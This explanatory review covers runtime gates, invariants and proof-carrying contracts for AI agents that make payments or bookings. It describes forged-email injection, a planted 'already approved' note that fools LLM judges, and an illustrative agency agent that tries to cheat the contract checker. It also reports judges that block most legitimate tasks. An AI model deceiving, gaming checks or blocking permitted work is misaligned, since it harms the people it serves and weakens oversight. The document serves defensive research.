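An earlier study had much more success with automatic invariants. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Trace2Inv, a tool that learns what normal transactions look like and blocks those that differ. It starts from 23 templates, such as "no withdrawal exceeds ___", and fills in the blanks from 70% of a contract's past transactions. For many templates, it uses the largest value in those transactions.

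The theft of about 33.8 million dollars from Harvest Finance in October 2020 shows why this can work. Harvest accepted deposits of USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar, and issued shares in return. In each round of the attack, the attacker:

1. used borrowed money to push up the price of USDC on another exchange;
2. deposited 49.98 million USDC in Harvest, which relied on that price and issued too many shares;
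3. brought the price back down;
4. exchanged the shares for 50.30 million USDC.

The attacker did this three times in one transaction. That transaction withdrew more money and used more computation than any before it, and it was the first in which another program, rather than a user's own account, made the withdrawal. A simple limit on any one of these three things would have blocked the theft, even if no one understood the pricing flaw.

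Chen and colleagues tested Trace2Inv on 27 attacks that had each cost more than 300,000 dollars. They measured false blocks on the 30% of transactions that the tool had not learned from. The table shows some of the templates and the two best combinations:

| Condition | Attacks blocked, out of 27 | Honest transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A call starts with no more computing allowance than earlier calls | 18 | 2.4% |
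| The values that determine a payment stay within past limits | 18 | 1.6% |
| No withdrawal exceeds the largest past withdrawal | 17 | 0.4% |
| The caller is a user's account, not a program | 15 | 0.2% |
| Prices stay within their past range, plus a margin | 5 | 22.3% |
| Combination that blocked the most attacks | 23 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false blocks | 20 | 0.28% |

The price range did badly because, as with the Inverse Finance invariant, prices soon leave their past range. The count of false blocks may be slightly too high, because two transactions that Trace2Inv first seemed to have blocked wrongly turned out to be unreported thefts.

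The researchers also considered how an attacker who knew the limits would respond. The limit on the computing allowance blocked 18 attacks, but in 17 of them the attacker could have evaded it with a small change and kept most of the profit. The combination that blocked 23 attacks was harder to evade, and only three of those attackers could have got around it. Honest users can sometimes adapt too. In a sample of ten honest transactions blocked by the withdrawal limit, every user could have split the transaction into smaller ones.

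Some of these results no longer hold, because an Ethereum upgrade in 2025 let user accounts run code. Attackers can now get around the rule that the caller must be a user's account, which both combinations include. Only two attacks were blocked by this rule and no other, so the combination that blocked 23 would probably still block about 21.

### Why the two studies disagree

Trace2Inv blocked up to 23 of 27 attacks, while the three tools that Bobadilla and colleagues tested found only 2 of 28 invariants. These figures are not directly comparable, because a tool can block an attack without finding the invariant it is scored against. For example, a limit on withdrawals could stop the Harvest theft, but it would not match an invariant that corrected the price. Trace2Inv was not among the three tools, so nobody has tested it on the 28 thefts.

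The attacks also differed. Of the 27 attacks in the earlier study, 17 used flash loans, which make for large transactions that stand out. The newer set includes many small thefts, as well as six contracts with no past transactions for a tool to learn from.

The tools also differ in quality. Chen and colleagues ran InvCon+ on their own set of 27 attacks, and it blocked only 3. Its invariants together would also have refused 74% of honest transactions.

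The Trace2Inv figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best combinations using the same 27 attacks. Chen, Minwalla and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts*, later tested both combinations on 37 attacks, 21 of them from the earlier study. One combination blocked 34 attacks with a false-block rate of 3.14%, and the other blocked 29 with a rate of 0.23%. These results are reassuring, though several researchers worked on both studies.

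The 2025 study also shows that false-block rates from one set of contracts may not apply to another. Its own system, CrossGuard, refuses unfamiliar combinations of calls. On the 37 hacked services, it blocked 35 attacks and an average of 0.26% of legitimate transactions. In tests on three of the most widely used services, the false-block rate was 0.24% on Uniswap but over 7% on both Aave and Lido, where other developers keep finding new ways to combine calls. If an administrator had approved each new legitimate combination within a day, the rate would have fallen to 0.5% on Aave and 2% on Lido.

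### What carries over to the firm's agent

The firm can copy the replay method by running a new condition over last year's payments and having someone read the refusals before the condition takes effect. This would have exposed the Yearn mistake immediately. The firm should check each condition separately, because a busy tool with no problems can hide a condition that refuses most of the calls to another tool, as BeautyChain and grok did in the overall average.

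A firm's replay will be less exact because it needs the records as they were on the day of each payment, and many databases keep only the current list of suppliers.

The results for postconditions are the hardest to apply to the firm's agent. One of the 28 invariants would have protected ERC20TokenBank, a service that lost 111,000 dollars through an exchange at a bad rate. With this invariant, the contract makes the exchange and then checks that it has received at least 99.5% of the amount it put in. If it hasn't, the blockchain undoes the exchange. The firm can't undo an exchange at a bank, so its agent would have to check a binding quote beforehand.

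Smart contracts can also read more of the relevant facts. A token balance on a blockchain is the asset itself, while the firm's ledger is a record of money held at a bank, so the ledger can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong. Contracts have a similar problem when they depend on outside information such as market prices, and the largest family among the 28 thefts involved prices. The firm depends on outside facts, such as whether the goods arrived, far more often.

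The attackers in these studies were also mostly outsiders, so a rule about who may call a function could keep them out. That rule would not stop the firm's agent, which is an authorised caller even when a forged email has misled it. Limits learned from past behaviour can also miss an agent's harmful payments. The Harvest attacker needed an extraordinary transaction to make a profit, but an agent can do harm with a payment of normal size, such as 4,000 on an invoice for 400.

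## Harmful actions that satisfy every constraint

A gate must allow or block an action before it runs, using only the proposed action and the records so far. It therefore cannot enforce some conditions that depend on what the agent will do next, or on what the agent would have done after reading a different email.

### What a check before execution can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does the gate in front of the firm's payment tool. Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

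1. Whether a run breaks the policy depends on that run alone, and not on other runs that could have happened.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. An example is "No supplier receives more than 5,000 in a day". A run breaks this policy at one payment, and later payments can't undo the breach.

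"The agent eventually pays every invoice" is not a safety property, because no step can break it for good. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent could still pay it tomorrow. If the agent must instead pay within 30 days, an unpaid invoice on day 31 is a permanent breach, but a gate that can only refuse actions can't make the payment happen.

Policies against information leaks fail the first condition. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and a gate can't check this because it observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". Schneider notes that this also stops runs that would have been harmless, and that the strictest policy stops everything.

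### Irreversible actions, fallible judges and unlimited data

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents that use tools. Ray wants a gate that stops every forbidden sequence of actions and never interferes with a permitted one. Assuming the checks in its rules always return correct answers, the gate can do both if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether the actions so far are still acceptable.

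A rule that requires a later action is harder to enforce when the earlier action is irreversible. Suppose the agent must eventually send a confirmation after every payment. Software can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the agent has written the confirmation, and Atomix holds back irreversible calls in a similar way. A gate that must allow or refuse the payment immediately cannot enforce it. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the payment can't be undone. If the gate refuses, it also blocks agents that would have sent one.

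Other rules depend on questions that code can't answer reliably, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate then needs a judge, usually a language model, to score each action. Let β be the share of violations that the gate misses, and roc(β) the smallest share of legitimate actions it must block to keep misses at that level. Ray shows that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can do better than roc(β). A firm that will accept 5% misses and 10% false blocks therefore needs a judge for which roc(0.05) ≤ 0.10. A judge with more information may meet this requirement when one with less information can't.

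Repeated attempts make misses more likely. If an agent makes H forbidden attempts and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

With β = 5% and ten attempts, this is 40%.

The number of possible amounts and recipients is also unlimited, which can make a set of rules hard to analyse in advance, though it doesn't make a cap hard to enforce. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a rule set could ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. A program can determine this in a more limited language, where counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Daily caps can be written in this language, but the firm's procedure for cancelling reservations can't, because it lowers a counter. A policy compiler such as NOMOS could therefore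 be guaranteed to find every rule that never applies only if it restricted what the rules may express.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, describe a class of conditions that software can guarantee whatever the model does. They call a condition *boundary-enforceable* if it has the form

Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action a, and e is the effect that the software produces outside itself. This is the firm's admission rule with the external effect added.

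Moon and Varshney used the verification language Dafny to prove that the software surrounding the model in PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, produces only permitted effects. Their proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action, so the result holds for every possible action. They assume that every external effect passes through the verified interface, and they exclude properties of content, such as truthfulness.

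The guarantee has been described as independent of alignment, meaning that it doesn't rely on the model having good aims. This is true only of effects the policy forbids. If the policy permits payments to 40 suppliers, the proof holds whether the model pays the right one or the wrong one. The remaining harms fall into five classes, and for each, the question is whether another constraint would stop it.

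### The wrong choice among allowed values

Suppose the firm's agent also buys supplies. Suppliers 9 and 17, both on the approved list, offer the same paper, and supplier 9 charges 20% less. In its quotation, supplier 17 calls itself the most trusted name in the industry, and the agent orders from supplier 17. The invoice is genuine and within the cap.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the property that the agent lacks here. Let q be the user's request, d the material that the agent has to read, and δ an addition to that material that doesn't change the right answer. The agent has *judgment integrity* if its decision J stays the same for every such addition:

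J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The formula compares two runs, one with the flattering paragraph and one without it, so it fails Schneider's first condition, and a gate that checks a single run can't enforce it. Qu and colleagues find the same gap in existing defences. Systems that restrict tool calls, such as CaMeL, don't protect the agent's judgement, because an agent can make a biased choice without an unauthorised call. Software that removes planted instructions gives partial protection, but a flattering paragraph contains no instruction to remove.

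Adding a constraint works well when the right answer is already on record. For example, requiring every payment to match an open invoice stops the agent from paying 1,200 to the wrong approved supplier. But when the agent chooses between quotations, there is no recorded answer to check against. The firm could require the agent to choose the cheapest, which would make flattery useless but would also favour suppliers that deliver late or add charges afterwards.

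It may be better to run the agent twice, the second time with only a table of prices and delivery dates, and to have an employee make the decision if the answers differ. This compares the two runs, which a gate can't do. It requires a second run and some of the employee's time, and it doesn't help if the figures in the table are false.

### False records

An invoice forged well enough passes any check that reads only the records. The difference between records and the world is central to David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 theory of commercial security. *Commercial Security*, a short introduction to their ideas, explains that they regarded a company's data as a model of part of its business. Someone can check a stock list against the actual stock, and a ledger against the money the company holds.

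Clark and Wilson called agreement between records and the world *external consistency*, and agreement among the records *internal consistency*. The rule that debits equal credits concerns only internal consistency.

Clark and Wilson relied mainly on dividing work between people to keep records true. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The records should then match what actually happened unless some of these people conspire.

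*Three-way matching* turns this into a check on payments. The gate compares the invoice with the firm's own order and with the warehouse's delivery note:

```
pay(r, x, i)        -- added to the existing precondition
  requires  invoice i names an order o that the firm placed with r
            price(i) = price(o)
            quantity(i) <= delivered(o) - already_paid_for(o)
            x = price(i) * quantity(i)
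```

Suppose the firm ordered 100 boxes of paper at 12 each, and 80 have arrived. The gate accepts an invoice for 80 boxes, or 960, but refuses one for all 100. The check stops several kinds of fraud and misses others:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger invoices the firm for goods it never ordered | Refused |
| A supplier raises the price on the invoice from 12 to 15 | Refused |
| A forger copies a genuine invoice but gives a different bank account | Refused, because the account isn't on the list |
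| A forger first persuades the firm to change the supplier's account on the list | The forger gets the money |
| A warehouse employee records a delivery that never came | The supplier gets the money |
| The supplier delivers all 100 boxes, but the paper is unusable | The supplier gets the money |
| The agent can write orders and delivery notes, and invents both | The supplier gets the money |

Matching requires somebody to enter every order before the firm buys anything and to count every delivery. If the warehouse records Monday's delivery on Wednesday, the gate blocks a correct payment for two days. Legal advice and software subscriptions have no delivery note, so a manager has to confirm them, which provides no protection if the manager approves everything.

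Freight and rounding make many genuine invoices differ slightly from the order, so firms often allow a tolerance. If a firm allows 2% and normally pays 15,000 a day, suppliers that all add 2% to their invoices can overcharge it by about 300 a day without failing any check.

The change of bank account is probably the most dangerous gap, because the order, the delivery and the invoice are all genuine. The forger can collect up to 5,000 a day until the real supplier asks about the missing payments. The firm can add a rule that blocks payments to a new account until an employee has called the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the request. Software can't verify that the call took place, only that somebody recorded it.

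The added rule is still worthwhile. An email was enough to redirect the money before, and now the forger also has to deceive or recruit an employee. But the check depends on a record that somebody could falsify.

### Omission

An agent that does nothing satisfies all four of the firm's conditions. It can still do harm, for example by leaving an invoice unpaid until the supplier stops delivering.

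In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) include required actions in their rules. In their example, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar must email all attendees immediately after it changes an event. They put this rule on a "mustlist", beside lists of flows that the software blocks, allows or refers to the user.

A gate can enforce part of such a rule by refusing every other call until the agent has sent the emails. But the agent may stop without sending them, and then the meeting has moved and nobody has been notified. A single tool that both changes the event and sends the emails is safer.

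The firm can use ordinary scheduled software to handle unpaid invoices. Each morning, the software could list the invoices due within five days and alert an employee. It could also pay them automatically, but then it would pay any forged invoice that the agent had rightly left unpaid.

A required action can also conflict with a constraint. If an invoice for 7,500 is due today, the deadline requires the firm to pay in full and the cap forbids it, so someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Every false block is also an omission, because the supplier doesn't get its money on time. Tightening the constraints to reduce other kinds of harm may therefore increase harm by omission.

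### Harm in the meaning of a text

Doshi and colleagues also describe a case with no attacker and only legitimate recipients. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The firm's agent could similarly tell supplier 17 what supplier 9 charges, or agree to a price increase in a reply to an approved address.

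Some constraints can prevent leaks of private data without interpreting the text of a message. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label the data it returns, so that software can track private data and apply policies that keep it out of emails to people who shouldn't see it. They tested a formal model of this design with Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples in runs of limited length. Alloy found leaks in the model without the policies, but none once they were added. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the policies, and its protection would depend on correct labels.

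The strictest version of the rule forbids the agent to send any email once it has read the calendar. This would prevent it from leaking a competitor's price, but it would also block most of the notifications the agent is required to send. The firm could instead limit the agent to fixed messages, such as "We paid invoice 88 on 3 March". That would also prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer answer suppliers' questions.

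Checking free text requires a judge, and Ray's experiments give some idea of the drawbacks. Twenty-three models scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray then used half the data to set each judge's threshold, with a method that guarantees a maximum average miss rate on similar cases.

With the maximum miss rate set at 5%, the method made every judge block everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 attackers' goals to certify 5%, and each half contained only 17 or 18. With the maximum set at 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. More data would probably have allowed a looser threshold.

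Judges can also be manipulated by the text they read. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Ray also ran a small agent live, with two small models as judges:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, out of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
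| None | 0% | 45 | 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18% |

The fall from 45 attacks to 30 is not statistically significant. The stricter judge clearly prevented attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. Better judges would probably interfere less with ordinary work.

In a further comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. A refusal changes what the agent does next, and the next attempt may be worse. Ray proves that recordings of an agent without a gate can't, in general, show how well the gate will perform. The same caution applies if the firm tests a new condition by replaying last year's payments.

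### Effects that the state doesn't record

Suppose the firm has 120,000 in its account on Thursday and owes its employees 90,000 in wages on Friday. A separate payroll system records the wages owed, and the payment gate has no access to it. On Thursday the agent pays genuine invoices totalling 45,000 that aren't due for another two weeks. Every payment is under its cap and goes to the right supplier, but the firm can't pay all its employees on Friday.

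This problem is hard to foresee, but the firm can easily fix it by connecting the two systems and counting the wages as money already set aside. The agent can then spend at most 30,000, including fees.

Doshi and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Designers list everyone the system affects and what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss and ask which actions could cause it. For the firm, the list would include "employees receive their wages on time", although employees play no part in paying invoices.

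The method finds some missing constraints, but it can't show that none remain. Each new constraint also needs a source of data, which may be wrong. Once the gate reads the payroll system, for example, an error there can block genuine payments or let the agent spend the wages.

### A proof with every call

Ciliberto and colleagues state the conditions under which records that satisfy the constraints imply that the world is safe. In their framework, Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent attaches a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

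The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof has to cover every state that it can't rule out. If v is what the agent sees, it must prove that

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): the call passes the two-part admission rule in s

C is again the agreed constraint, and "active" means that the contract is in force. Because the world may change while the agent works on its proof, the agent also has to show that the call would still be acceptable after a stated number of the Airlock's control steps, which run regularly between calls. The proof expires after that number of steps. This deals with the stale evidence that a refinement type checker can't detect, as long as the model of the control steps covers everything that other people and systems might do in the meantime.

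The travel contract shows how this works between parties who don't trust each other. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or if 30 days pass without success.

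In the session that Ciliberto and colleagues use as an illustration, the agency's agent tries to cheat:

| What the agent tries | What the Airlock does |
|---|---|
| Book a hotel that pays the agency a commission | Rejects the call, because the hotel has no rating |
| Have that hotel rated, then ask again | Returns 5 both times |
| Book another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros | Runs the call |
| Send the passport to an address from a forged visa email | Rejects the call |
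| Collect the fee before the visa arrives | Rejects the call |
| Collect the fee once the trip is booked and the visa granted | Pays, without asking the family |

The Airlock doesn't detect the commission or the forged email. It rejects the calls because the agent can't prove something false.

### Ratings that become facts

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the contract names an "expert", here a language model with a fixed prompt, whose answer both parties agree in advance to accept. The Airlock records the rating, and proofs can then use it like any other fact. The proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but the hotel may still be terrible.

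Recording the expert's answer prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets the rating it wants. Suppose the expert wrongly gives a bad hotel a 7 10% of the time. An agent that could ask five times, with independent answers, would get a 7 at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a recorded answer, the probability stays at 10%. But an agency with twenty bad partner hotels could have each one rated once, and the chance that at least one passes would be 88%.

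Hotels can also write their descriptions to impress the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on misleading examples, fixing which evidence they receive and limiting repeated attempts. These measures may reduce errors, but the Airlock still can't prove an expert's judgement.

### When compliance implies safety

Let w be the actual state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the recorded state s describes it correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the world stays safe throughout the contract if the software works as specified and two further conditions hold:

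- *Fidelity*: ρ(w, s) is true when the contract starts, and every action and outside event keeps it true.
- *Adequacy*: if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

Proving adequacy for a budget takes only simple arithmetic. Let a(w) be the money that services have charged, b(s) the money set aside in the records, and B the budget. If the description is correct, a(w) ≤ b(s). The constraint guarantees b(s) ≤ B, so a(w) ≤ B.

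False records are usually failures of fidelity, but this depends on what a record means. If an entry means "supplier 17 is owed 1,200", a forged invoice makes it false. If it means only "an invoice for 1,200 arrived", the entry is true, but its truth no longer guarantees that the payment is right, so the failure is one of adequacy. The firm can choose what its records mean, but it still has to deal with the forgery as one kind of failure or the other.

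Bad choices, harmful messages and the missed wages are failures of adequacy, because the records are correct and the constraint doesn't rule out the harm. The theorem mostly doesn't cover omissions. If a contract has a deadline, Ciliberto and colleagues can guarantee that settlement or termination begins in time, because the Airlock acts on its own, but not that the agent finishes its work or that a bank completes a transfer.

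The theorem therefore leaves all five classes in place, but the firm can use it to decide what to investigate. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend arranging all the assumptions in a tree and deciding, for each one, whether somebody can prove it, take responsibility for it or reduce the risk, or whether the parties accept the risk. In the firm's tree, the bank might take responsibility for the maximum fee and the warehouse for the delivery notes.

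### The case for proofs, and their limits

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that it is easier to state what must stay true than to list every action that would keep it true. For a self-driving car, defining a crash is easy, but listing every situation in which braking or steering would cause one is much harder. In their approach, the people who write the contract state the condition and model the tools, and the agent has to justify each action. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the trusted software can stay small even when the reasoning is difficult.

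They prove that the condition the agent must show is a weakest precondition, so no other safe rule could allow more calls given the same tool models and view of the state. They add that the guarantee holds even if the agent is hijacked, that both parties can inspect the software, and that the agency gets its fee without the family's approval. They know of no other approach that offers all three.

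For the firm's own agent, a proof has little advantage over an ordinary gate, because code can check the list with a lookup and the cap with an addition. A proof would add work without allowing any more payments. Proofs become useful when a condition involves hidden information or several services at once, or when the other party has reason to cheat.

The framework also has limits that its designers acknowledge:

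- A contract can require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match. Every call would then comply, and the trip would be useless.
- The agent may not find a proof before it expires, even if the action is safe.
- If the agent runs on another company's model, that company receives whatever the agent reads, including anything confidential.
- A contract can serve both parties and harm somebody else.
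- The theory covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave several agents that share resources to a second paper.

The definitions and proofs are available in Lean, so others can check them by computer. But Ciliberto and colleagues have yet to test whether people can write contracts that express what they intend, or whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. They want any such test to report completed tasks as well as violations and refusals, because an Airlock that rejected every call would have no violations but would complete no tasks.
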